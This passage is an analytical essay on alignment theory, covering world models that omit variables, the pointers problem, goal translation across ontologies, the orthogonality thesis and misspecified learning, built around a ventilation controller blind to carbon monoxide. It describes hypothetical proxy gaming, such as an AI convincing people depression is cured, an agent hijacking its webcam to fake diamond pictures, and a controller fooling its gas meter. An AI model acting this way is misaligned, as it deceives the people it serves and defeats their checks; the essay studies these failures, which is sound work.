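which is the expected immediate reward for an action A chosen by π, plus the discounted value of the next state S′. Two world models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that only uses those policies and functions will plan equally well with either model.

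Suppose the designer of the ventilation system also wants the building to be quiet at night, but the inspector rates only the air. Noise doesn't affect the air or the ratings. World models with and without a variable for noise will give the same updates for every value function that depends only on the air. Training for value equivalence therefore gives the agent no reason to include noise, and an agent with limited memory has a reason to leave it out. If the designer notices the problem and starts to reward quiet, the existing model won't have the variable the new reward depends on.

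More varied planning reduces this freedom. A model with 100 states and 2 actions has 19,800 transition probabilities that can vary independently. Grimm and colleagues proved that planning with m suitably independent policies and k independent value functions leaves at most 100 × (200 − mk) dimensions free. Two policies and 10 functions leave up to 18,000, while two policies and 100 functions leave none, so the only value-equivalent model is the true one. An agent with many kinds of goals is therefore less likely to have a model that omits a variable than an agent with one kind, which is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

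Dropping variables can be an advantage. In tests on three small tasks, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes it as a feature of the method that it can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

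Carbon monoxide affects the inspector's ratings, so a model would have to include it to be value equivalent in every situation. But a learner can only compare its updates with the data it has, and a model that includes only smoke matches the training data closely.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which matched the strongest programs at Go, chess and shogi using a model it had learned itself. It is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, and never has to predict what the board or screen will look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 80 MuZero agents trained on a pole-balancing task, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards accurately over short horizons, but the errors grew over longer ones and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. When the researchers removed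 the learned policy that normally guides the search, planning with the model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reconstructed observations from MuZero's internal states. The states were better in two board games than in three Atari games, and became less accurate in longer simulations, although planning could correct some of the errors. The researchers had added reconstruction to the training, which rewards a model for keeping details that ordinary MuZero could drop. Neither study identifies a particular variable that MuZero lacks, but they show that a system can perform very well with a model that is reliable mainly for its own usual behaviour, and a distinguishing situation may fall outside that range.

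### The natural-abstraction argument

The reasons given so far to expect a variable come from the agent's task. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gives a reason based on the structure of the world. Most details of an object have no predictable effect on anything far away. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone across the field, because the motion of the air between them masks its effect. Only a much smaller amount of information still matters at that distance, such as the tree's location, size and species. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes everything about an object that matters far away and the summary doesn't depend much on exactly what counts as far away.

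A system with limited capacity can't keep track of every molecule, so it has to use summaries to predict what happens far away. Different systems should then arrive at similar concepts, and people should share many of them because they have to predict the same world. This would explain why networks with different designs and training data all seem to have a simple representation of "tree".

The carbon monoxide level is a good candidate for a natural abstraction because it summarizes the positions of an enormous number of molecules and predicts whether people in the room will fall ill. But the argument gives us reason to expect a system to learn the level only if the system has to predict something that depends on it. The ventilation controller predicts smoke and temperature, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

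Human values are a harder case. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction and that values are part of the information it contains, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. He puts the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. Most of his doubt is about how to treat properties of natural abstractions and whether natural abstraction is the right way to think about the question. The 70% is a personal judgement from 2020, and it covers only whether the variable is present. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that a system with such an embedding would end up pursuing human values after training on human feedback.

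### Orbits and chess

Later experiments give mixed support to the idea that good predictors converge on human concepts. The clearest negative result comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then tested whether it had learned the Newtonian quantities behind the orbits. When they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, its predictions were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In five samples of solar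 systems, the search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without applying the variable a physicist would use. It is weaker evidence that the variable is absent, because Vafa and colleagues tested what the network did after further training and didn't look for force in its activations. Part of the failure also has a physical explanation. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The network therefore didn't need the mass to predict orbits, and the positions contained little information about it. This doesn't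 explain why the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong, since the positions show how far apart the bodies are.

Chess provides the strongest positive evidence. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, so any human concepts it contains can't come from imitation. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested for two groups of concepts. The first came from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a hand-written chess engine, and the second was 116 concepts for specific features such as forks, pins and open files. They sampled positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes that could use only a small number of AlphaZero's activations.

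The probes found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. From the tenth layer on, after 64,000 training steps, they predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

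The probes' accuracy was low for the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and close to zero for a few other concepts. A disproportionate number of these concepts involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probes may be responsible, since there are many pawns on the board and the probes had to rely on few activations. For other concepts, such as threats and the difference in pieces, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped. AlphaZero may compute these, use them and then discard them, or it may store them later in a form that linear probes can't read. In the first case, an objective attached to the last layer would have no access to a variable the network had computed earlier.

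Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They compared its internal states on 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games. In one late layer, the states from its own games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games covered 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. They then picked out directions that looked new and showed examples of them to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters chose its move more often on new puzzles, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain because each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles of varying difficulty and there was no comparison group.

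The grandmaster study shows that human and machine concepts only partly overlap. A missing variable would be in the part of human knowledge that the machine lacks, which Schut and colleagues describe but didn't study. The chess results also come from conditions that favour representing human concepts, because AlphaZero's input includes the entire board and concepts such as king safety help to decide who wins. By contrast, the controller in the ventilation example has no measurement of carbon monoxide, which rarely changes the best action once smoke and temperature are known.

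### Broadly trained models in 2026

These networks were all trained on a single game or a narrow set of simulations. The leading models of 2026 learn from large amounts of text, images and code, and many are then trained on a wide variety of tasks. A model that has to predict what people write about boilers, gas leaks and poisoning would do worse without a concept of carbon monoxide. The theorems about competence and the natural-abstraction argument both suggest that such models will have variables for most things that people often discuss and that matter to many tasks. A completely missing concept is therefore a less likely explanation of failure in these models than in the simple controller.

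But to control the fans, the agent needs both the concept of carbon monoxide and a state that tracks how much of it is in this building tonight. A broadly trained model connected to the same smoke sensor and thermometer would be just as unable to detect the gas, though it could represent its own uncertainty. It might work out from the boiler's age that a leak was possible, and ask for a gas detector or run the fans as a precaution. Whether it did so would depend on its goal as well as its knowledge.

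Smaller systems that carry out part of a larger job could also plausibly still lack the variable. A general model might write the plan for a building and leave the fans to a controller trained on a few months of local data. The general model's knowledge of carbon monoxide would not help during a boiler fault unless some of it reached the controller.

The hardest cases may involve differences that rarely affect anything a model has to predict. Suppose a company wants an agent to solve its customers' problems, and the agent sees only what customers write in the chat. Some customers leave satisfied because their problem is solved, and others because they wrongly believe it is. If both groups write the same messages and give the same ratings, and the agent never sees what happens afterwards, neither prediction nor reward gives it a reason to tell them apart. The agent may have a good general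 concept of a solved problem and still have no variable for whether this customer's problem is solved.

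## Whether a goal can refer to something the agent does not represent

If the agent in that example has been working towards grateful messages, the company might try to fix it by rewriting its instructions to state that the real goal is to solve problems. But the agent predicts the same messages whether a problem is solved or only seems to be, so it gives both outcomes the same score however the goal is worded.

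### The pointers problem

Wentworth raised a more general version of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, which treats a person as an idealized decision-maker with a causal model of the world. A few of the model's variables are observations, but most are latent variables such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. Call all of these variables together X. The person's utility function u gives a score to each possible value of X, and the person chooses the action a with the highest expected score:

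E[ u(X) | a ]

The expectation comes from the person's own model, but the person wants a high score at the true value of X, not at anyone's estimate of it. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would want your name to be on the plaque, even though you would never find out if someone left it off.

To help this person, an AI needs a way to evaluate u, whose inputs are variables in the person's model. The pointers problem is to specify which functions, if any, of variables in the world or in the AI's model correspond to those inputs, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks an answer exists in many cases. For example, a tree is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize it.

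A goal can refer to something that does not exist. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be content with a false belief that they are. Since there are no ghosts, their happiness has no true value for the AI to raise. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives a plainer example of an agent whose task is to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

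In Wentworth's other main example, an AI has a person rank pictures of possible worlds. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in an obscure country. The AI hasn't yet learned that this matters, so it doesn't choose pictures that show the killings, and the person usually misses them. When mass graves do appear, they are mostly in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

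These two examples fail for different reasons. Nothing in the world matches the idea of a ghost. The killings are real, and the AI may represent them accurately, but the ratings are inaccurate because they depend on what the person noticed, as with the robot claw that only seemed to grasp the ball. In the ventilation example, the gas is real and the ratings are accurate, but nothing in the controller's model corresponds to the gas.

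We could try to repair the genocide example by having the AI describe its possible actions and asking the person to rank them. Wentworth replies that this only works if the person can predict what the actions would lead to. Someone from a premodern society couldn't rank a plan involving genetic engineering, because their world model doesn't include it. So either the person or the AI can lack the variable. An AI that reasons with the person's model will make the same mistakes the person would, while an AI that reasons with its own model may find that the model lacks the variables the person's utility function takes as inputs.

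### Convincing people that depression is cured

Demski's commentary on *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of people who want to get rid of depression. An AI that models the symptoms but has no variable for depression itself might adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured.

Demski doesn't spell out how this would happen, but it could happen through human ratings. Suppose people rate the AI highly when they believe there is less depression. The AI has to predict those ratings, so it has a variable for what people believe. Treating the symptoms and misleading people both change those beliefs, and an objective that depends on the beliefs scores both equally. This is proxy substitution with human belief as the proxy. It is more dangerous than the smoke version because a capable agent that talks to people can change what they believe, while the ventilation controller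 can't make the inspector's gas meter read low when the gas level is high.

The example is hypothetical, and training could instead attach the objective to the number and severity of people's symptoms, which the AI does represent.

Demski also reworks the ghost example to make the missing match matter more. In this version, people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering family members by saying these please their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned there were no ghosts, they could keep the values and drop the explanation, drop everything the ghosts justified, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, so an AI couldn't determine what to aim for just by predicting that reaction perfectly.

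A commenter on Demski's post replies that most of a person's values don't depend on any one variable, so someone who stops believing in ghosts will still protect their family. This seems right about people, and it makes a total collapse of their values unlikely. It is less reassuring about a machine with one narrow goal. If the ventilation controller lacks the variable for carbon monoxide, no other goal would lead it to protect the people in the building.

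### Translating a goal by best fit

Wentworth prefers to translate the person's goal into the AI's model as faithfully as possible. The earliest worked example is de Blanc's method for an agent that replaces its ontology. The agent has an old model O₀, a utility function U on the states of O₀, and a new model O₁. De Blanc looks for a mapping φ from each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The agent can then score a state of O₁ by taking the expected value of U under that distribution.

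To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a mapping in the other direction, called φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The two mappings should let either model simulate the other. For example, we can take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect in the new model directly. If T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are the two models' transition probabilities for action a, de Blanc wants to make

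D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹)

as small as possible, summed over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Two similar terms compare what the models predict the agent will observe.

De Blanc tested this on the agent whose corridor turns out to have five positions, not four. A simple search from random starting mappings got stuck in several different solutions, so de Blanc kept the best of 10 runs. The best mapping matched the two ends of the corridor with certainty, matched the new second and fourth positions to the old second and third, and split the new middle position about equally between those two.

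The agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end, so its new utilities were 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If it had wanted to stand at the old second position instead, the same mapping would have given the five new positions utilities of 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the agent would have gone to the second one. The old corridor had only two middle positions, so nothing determines whether the old goal referred to this position, but the method still returns a definite goal.

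Whatever mapping φ we choose, the translated utility is a function of the new model's states, so it loses any distinction that the new model doesn't make. A best-fit mapping can therefore substitute a proxy for the original goal.

We can see this by translating the designer's goal into the ventilation controller's model, leaving out temperature for simplicity. Suppose that out of 1,000 nights, 80 have a fire with both smoke and carbon monoxide, 18 have carbon monoxide without smoke, and the rest have neither. The correlation between smoke and carbon monoxide is still about 0.9. The designer's utility is −1 for a night with carbon monoxide and 0 for a night without. If φ matches each of the controller's states to the mix of nights on which it occurred, a smoky night gets a utility of −1 and a smokeless night gets −18/920, or about −0.02. A night with a boiler fault is smokeless, so it also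 gets −0.02. The translated goal is to reduce smoke, which is the same goal the controller learned in training without any explicit translation.

The right-hand end of the corridor can be translated because the new model still has a state for it. In general, a best-fit mapping preserves the goal if the intended variable is a function of the new model's state, and otherwise it substitutes a proxy. De Blanc's method measures how well the two models agree overall, and they can agree closely even when the intended variable is missing. It doesn't check whether the mapping has preserved the goal or substituted a proxy.

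A more detailed world model can still leave it unclear what the goal refers to. Arbital's article on ontology identification says that a diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon, counts as carbon. The article compares this to deciding whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once we describe people in terms of their brain regions and cognitive abilities. We may know all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree, because the answer depends on what we value. Comparing how two models predict observations can't settle that. The discussion of *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay that criticizes separating values from beliefs, similarly concludes that the translated values will differ from the originals.

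### When a translation is certain to exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of another's. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. A latent variable is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own.

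The temperature of a gas in a container is approximately natural for two separate regions of the gas. The temperature can be measured in either region, and given the temperature, the exact state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that a person can be certain of a translation exactly when the person's variable is natural. If it is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine its value. The AI's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must account for the person's variable. If the person's variable is not natural, the translation can fail. The AI could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation, and the person's variable is then a function of the AI's only if X₁ determines it. The AI could equally use X₂, so a guaranteed translation requires X₂ to determine it too.

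The ventilation controller fails in this way. Let X₁ be smoke and X₂ be temperature. With the training correlations, carbon monoxide nearly satisfies mediation, because the correlation between smoke and temperature drops from 0.5 to about −0.1 when we hold carbon monoxide fixed. But it does not satisfy redundancy, because temperature accounts for only 36% of the variance in carbon monoxide. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, and the controller can summarize its world by the smoke level, which doesn't determine the carbon monoxide level.

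The theorem also covers approximate cases. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. But many pairs of observations don't have even an approximate natural latent variable, and the theorem assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions.

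A translation can also help an AI learn from mistaken ratings, such as those in the genocide example. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the AI model what the evaluator believes happened and treat the rating as a judgement of that. The paper describes a person's ontology as a list of features, each present to some degree in every outcome. The person's rating is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present.

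In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, and the relevant features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one piece and so believes that none of the four has one. The ratings are therefore consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, and an AI could conclude that vulnerabilities are good. If the evaluator also rates a fifth piece and notices its vulnerability, the ratings determine the weight, provided that the AI knows what the evaluator believed about each piece. This works even though the evaluator still misjudges the earlier piece.

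In practice, nobody can list all the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré prove that another model can replace the person's own if a linear function converts its features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest adapting large pretrained models for this purpose. The ventilation controller's model could not replace the person's, because no weighted sum of smoke and temperature gives the carbon monoxide level on every night.

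Demski wants the AI to fail gracefully if there is no good translation, instead of using the best one available. Wentworth thinks a general method for matching variables is probably possible, but concedes that it should report an error where it finds no match. An error would prevent the AI from silently substituting a proxy. It is hard to decide how close a match has to be. Smoke accounted for 81% of the variance in carbon monoxide during training, so a method with a threshold of 80% would accept smoke as a match. The match also has to hold in the situations the agent's own plans bring about, and there may be little data on those.

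### The person's own standards and a fixed model

Demski is not convinced that translation is the right aim. A person who wants an AI's help only needs to trust its estimates, and has no special reason to want its variables to resemble their own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. You might trust this person's judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if the theory divides the condition up in ways you can't follow. Demski therefore suggests that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, judged by people's own beliefs, track what they care about well.

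By this standard, the ventilation controller fails as soon as its designer thinks about boilers, because the designer knows that a boiler can produce carbon monoxide without smoke. The designer doesn't need to compare the two models. But the standard depends on what the designer knows, so a designer who thought that only fires produce carbon monoxide would approve the controller, and the people in the building would be no safer.

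In a review of Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy suggests building the goal into a fixed model. This model has a set of states and a reward r for each, but leaves the probabilities of moving between states partly open. The agent can consider many hypotheses about the world, with states at any level of detail. Each hypothesis must come with an interpretation map ι, which takes every detailed state s to a state of the fixed model in a way that respects the model's rules. The reward for s is then r(ι(s)). The agent can learn which hypothesis is true without having to translate its goal.

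Arbital's diamond agent also had a fixed ontology, but it could only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. Kosoy's agent could accept quantum physics if there were a consistent way to read quantum states as arrangements of atoms. Whether such a reading exists depends on how much freedom the fixed model allows. If the model required ghosts to exist, every hypothesis would have to include something that counts as a ghost.

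A ventilation controller of this kind would have carbon monoxide in its fixed model, so each of its hypotheses would specify a gas level for every situation. Its sensors still wouldn't detect the gas, but it could act on the probability that gas was present. If it assigned a 2% chance to gas on a smokeless night, it would run the fans whenever the harm from the gas was more than 50 times the cost of the wasted heat.

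This avoids proxy substitution by ensuring the variable is present, which requires the designer to think of it in advance. The 2% also matters a great deal, and the controller may never observe anything that corrects it. Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can be sure to learn when different hypotheses predict the same observations.

Kosoy also agrees with Demski that the AI should start from the person's prior beliefs, so that the person has reason to approve of its choices. Kosoy says the AI could still do better than the person because it has different sensors and actions, including access to a computer. In the ventilation example, a gas meter would give the controller an advantage over a designer with the same beliefs.

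### The argument for the orthogonality thesis

The pointers problem is about giving an AI one particular goal, while the orthogonality thesis covers more or less any goal at any level of intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and observes that an intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". We can expand this remark into an argument:

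1. A planner can serve any objective that it can evaluate.
2. Every goal can be put as an objective that the planner can evaluate.
3. Therefore the planner can pursue any goal.

The premise about planners is plausible. If we replaced PlaNet's reward model with another function of the same states, its search would run as before and find different plans. Some objectives would be harder for it than others, such as one that scored a single plan at 1 and every other plan at 0, which would give the search no guidance. But this would make PlaNet bad at pursuing the goal and wouldn't change the goal itself.

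Some goals cannot be expressed as objectives for a planner because they depend on a variable missing from its world model. Let Z be the state of that model, so every objective the planner can evaluate is some function u(Z). Suppose the ventilation controller's model omits carbon monoxide, and a boiler fault and a quiet night give it the same Z. Then u(Z) has the same value in both cases, so no objective available to the controller expresses the goal of keeping carbon monoxide low, however good its planner is.

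Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are logically possible, so this doesn't refute it. For any planner that lacks a variable for carbon monoxide, there could be another, at least as intelligent, that has the variable and works to keep the air safe. This does refute a stronger claim that is easy to confuse with the thesis, that we could give any capable agent any goal without changing the rest of it.

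Bostrom's own qualifications come close to this point. He notes that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex goals. He also says that for an agent to "have" a goal at all, the goal may need to be integrated with its decision process, which could demand processing power and perhaps intelligence. A footnote adds that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. Another, citing de Blanc, mentions that an agent might have to change how it represents its goal when its ontology changes.

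A missing variable fits the requirement that a goal be integrated with the decision process, but it isn't a shortage of memory or processing power. The ventilation controller could have unlimited amounts of both and still have no information about the gas. Bostrom also notes that an agent might delete part of its utility function if storing it takes more resources than the small chance that it will matter justifies. An agent that did represent boiler faults could therefore delete the part of its goal that concerns them.

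### Three ways to defend the argument

A defender of the argument could reply that a goal can come with its own detector. To give the controller the goal of keeping carbon monoxide low, we would also install a gas meter. But the meter only measures how much gas is in the air now, and a planner needs to predict how much there will be if it runs the fans. With only the meter, the controller could follow a fixed rule, such as switching the fans on above a certain reading. To plan, it would have to learn how its actions affect the readings, and its world model would then have a variable for them. The detector works by changing the agent into one that represents something close to the gas. This supports the claim about possible agents, but not the claim that we can give any agent any goal.

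The detector's reading is also a proxy. Arbital describes an agent that tries to maximize the pictures of diamonds that its webcam receives. It would do best by having something take over the webcam and show it pictures, without making any diamonds. A controller that planned for low meter readings could similarly blow fresh air at the meter.

Another defence is that a goal can refer to a thing by description. In 1850, a doctor could try to stop whatever was causing cholera without knowing anything about bacteria. Arbital lists two descriptions that might pick out diamond in a world model whose contents nobody knows in advance. One is a structure made of parts that each connect to four similar parts, and the other is the cause of pictures of diamonds. Likewise, a ventilation controller's goal could be to keep people away from whatever made a certain group of residents ill.

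Such a goal gives the agent a reason to find out what it refers to. Suppose the controller thinks there is a 60% chance that smoke made the residents ill and a 40% chance that an invisible gas from the boiler did. It has two policies to choose from:

| Policy | Cost if smoke was the cause | Cost if gas was the cause | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fans only when there is smoke | 0 | 100 | 40 |
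| Run the fans all the time | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without more information, the controller should run the fans all the time, at a cost of 20. If it could learn the cause first, it would choose the lower-cost policy in each case, and its expected cost would be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8. Information that settles the question is worth the difference, 12, so the controller should run a gas test if the test costs less than that. This is the standard definition of the value of information. Bostrom also gives it, along with its consequence that information has no value if it can never affect a decision. For a controller whose goal is only to reduce smoke, a gas test is worth nothing unless gas helps to predict smoke.

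Controllers with these two goals would also respond differently to later discoveries. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. So if a controller with the final goal of reducing smoke found out about carbon monoxide, it would have no reason of its own to start reducing the gas. A controller with the descriptive goal could keep its goal and change only its belief about what had made the residents ill.

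Reference by description is the best of these defences for an agent with a rich world model, but the description has to use variables the agent already has. The goal in the example requires the controller to represent people, illness and causes. The original controller represents only smoke and temperature, and no description in those terms picks out carbon monoxide.

Descriptions can also be ambiguous. "What made the residents ill" could refer to the gas, the faulty boiler, or the landlord who never had it serviced. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead of pursuing a mixture of the possible meanings. But the agent could then fail to identify its programmers. If it defines programmers as consisting of atoms, it may not know where to find them after it starts modeling the world as quantum fields.

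The Arbital commenter who rejects hand-written goals objects that an agent wouldn't face this problem if it had learned from experience what "programmer" means. According to the commenter, Bostrom independently came up with the same objection and considered it serious. The objection is convincing for agents that already learn the meanings of words, including the broadly trained models of 2026. It is less convincing for the small controllers that such models might supervise, because those controllers have no words to start from.

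Finally, we could restrict the thesis to goals that the agent can represent. It is then very hard to deny, but it adds little to the premise that a planner can serve any objective it can evaluate. Whether the restriction matters depends on how we use the thesis. Bostrom uses it to warn that a superintelligent agent need not share any human values. His examples of possible final goals are counting grains of sand, making paperclips and calculating the digits of pi. An agent could easily represent all of these, so the restricted thesis is enough for his warning.

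The restricted thesis gives much less support to the hope that designers can give a capable agent whatever goal they choose. Bostrom suggests that if designers can successfully engineer an agent's goals, we can predict its behaviour from what they wanted it to do. For the ventilation controller, we would then predict that the fans come on during a boiler fault. They actually stay off, and to predict that we would need to know which variable the controller is pursuing in place of carbon monoxide.

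## Which represented variable takes the missing one's place

A natural guess is that the controller pursues the represented variable nearest to carbon monoxide. "Nearest" could mean the variable that best predicts the ratings, the one that is easiest to learn in training, or the one that is active inside the agent when the reward arrives, and these can be different variables. A controller that follows smoke and one that follows temperature would both leave the fans off during a boiler fault, but only the second would run them all day in a heatwave.

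### The best statistical fit

The inspector's ratings track the carbon monoxide level, so we can treat the learned objective as an estimate of C. Suppose it is a weighted sum, aS + bT, and training chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. This method is called least squares. At the best weights, the remaining error doesn't correlate with either S or T, which gives two equations:

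a + 0.5b = 0.9

0.5a + b = 0.6

The solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, so the learned proxy is 0.8S + 0.2T. It explains 84% of the variance in carbon monoxide (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). Temperature explains 36% on its own but adds only 3 percentage points to the 81% that smoke explains, because most of its information about the gas is already in the smoke reading.

By this standard, the nearest substitute is a mixture of the controller's two variables, smoke and temperature. Even a small weight on temperature can affect what the controller does. In a heatwave, a temperature four standard deviations above average raises the proxy as much as smoke one standard deviation above its average, so the controller may run the fans when the air is clean.

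The mixture also depends on the training data. Suppose most of the gas in another building comes from a boiler that overheats the rooms, and the correlation between gas and smoke is only 0.5 while the other two stay the same. Least squares then gives about 0.27S + 0.47T. This controller mostly follows temperature, while the first building's controller mostly follows smoke, even though both have the same sensors and designer.

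A more general result covers learners that don't fit weighted sums. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each one a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. If none of the hypotheses is true, it can't arrive at the truth. Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, such a learner ends up putting almost all its probability on the hypotheses that are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of misfit in de Blanc's method. If Q is the true distribution of an observation y, and Q_θ is the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts, the divergence is

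D(Q ‖ Q_θ) = E_Q[ ln( Q(y) / Q_θ(y) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over what actually happens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. It is zero if the predicted probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for the result. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over t observations, these ratios multiply the odds in favour of θ₁ over θ₂ by roughly

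exp( t [ D(Q ‖ Q_θ₂) − D(Q ‖ Q_θ₁) ] )

Even a small difference in divergence therefore makes the learner nearly certain eventually. Suppose a controller considers only two hypotheses, both false: the gas level is 0.9S plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, or it is 0.6T plus the same noise. The difference between their divergences is half the difference between their average squared errors, or ½(0.64 − 0.19) = 0.225. After 100 ratings, the evidence typically favours the smoke hypothesis by e^22.5, or about six billion to one. The controller would be almost certain of that hypothesis only because the other one fits even worse.

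Esponda and Pouzo note that for a linear model with normal errors, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is the least-squares fit. If the learner instead assumes errors with a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors more common, the best fit is the line that predicts the median. The nearest proxy therefore depends partly on what the learner assumes about noise. The usual ways of training neural networks to predict ratings reduce the same kind of misfit, so Berk's theorem is a reasonable guide to where training would end up with unlimited data and time, even though the networks aren't Bayesian learners.

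### When the agent's behaviour changes the best fit

Berk's theorem is about a learner that only observes. An agent's actions affect what it observes, and so they can also affect which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo define an equilibrium for this situation. Let σ(x) be the probability that the agent takes action x. The misfit of hypothesis θ is then a weighted average over actions:

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) D( Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x) )

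A strategy σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs give probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest K for σ. Actions the agent never takes have no weight in K, so its beliefs about them can be badly wrong.

One of their examples is a seller with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. On average, people buy 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high one, so the seller earns 68 or 20. The seller believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Matching the true averages would require a = 42 and b = 4, which the seller considers impossible.

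If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales correctly at that price, but it also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for earnings of 100, so the seller raises the price. Only 2 units sell at the high price, and every hypothesis that fits this predicts higher earnings at the low price. Neither price is therefore stable, and in the only equilibrium the seller charges 2 about 97% of the time and 10 otherwise.

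The ventilation controller could go through a similar cycle if the inspector kept rating the air and the controller kept learning. Running the fans in response to smoke also clears the gas from fires, so the remaining gas might come mainly from a boiler that overheats the rooms. Suppose that in the new data carbon monoxide has a correlation of 0.2 with smoke and 0.6 with temperature, and smoke and temperature have a correlation of 0.2. The best fit is now about 0.08S + 0.58T, so the controller starts following temperature and largely ignores smoke. Small fires then fill the building with smoke and gas again, and smoke becomes the better predictor. The nearest proxy has changed twice, although the designer's goal and the sensors haven't changed.

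Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not settle down. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that the agent's beliefs follow whichever hypotheses best fit the mix of actions it has taken so far. In some of their examples, the agent keeps switching actions but the share of time it spends on each converges, while in others the shares never converge.

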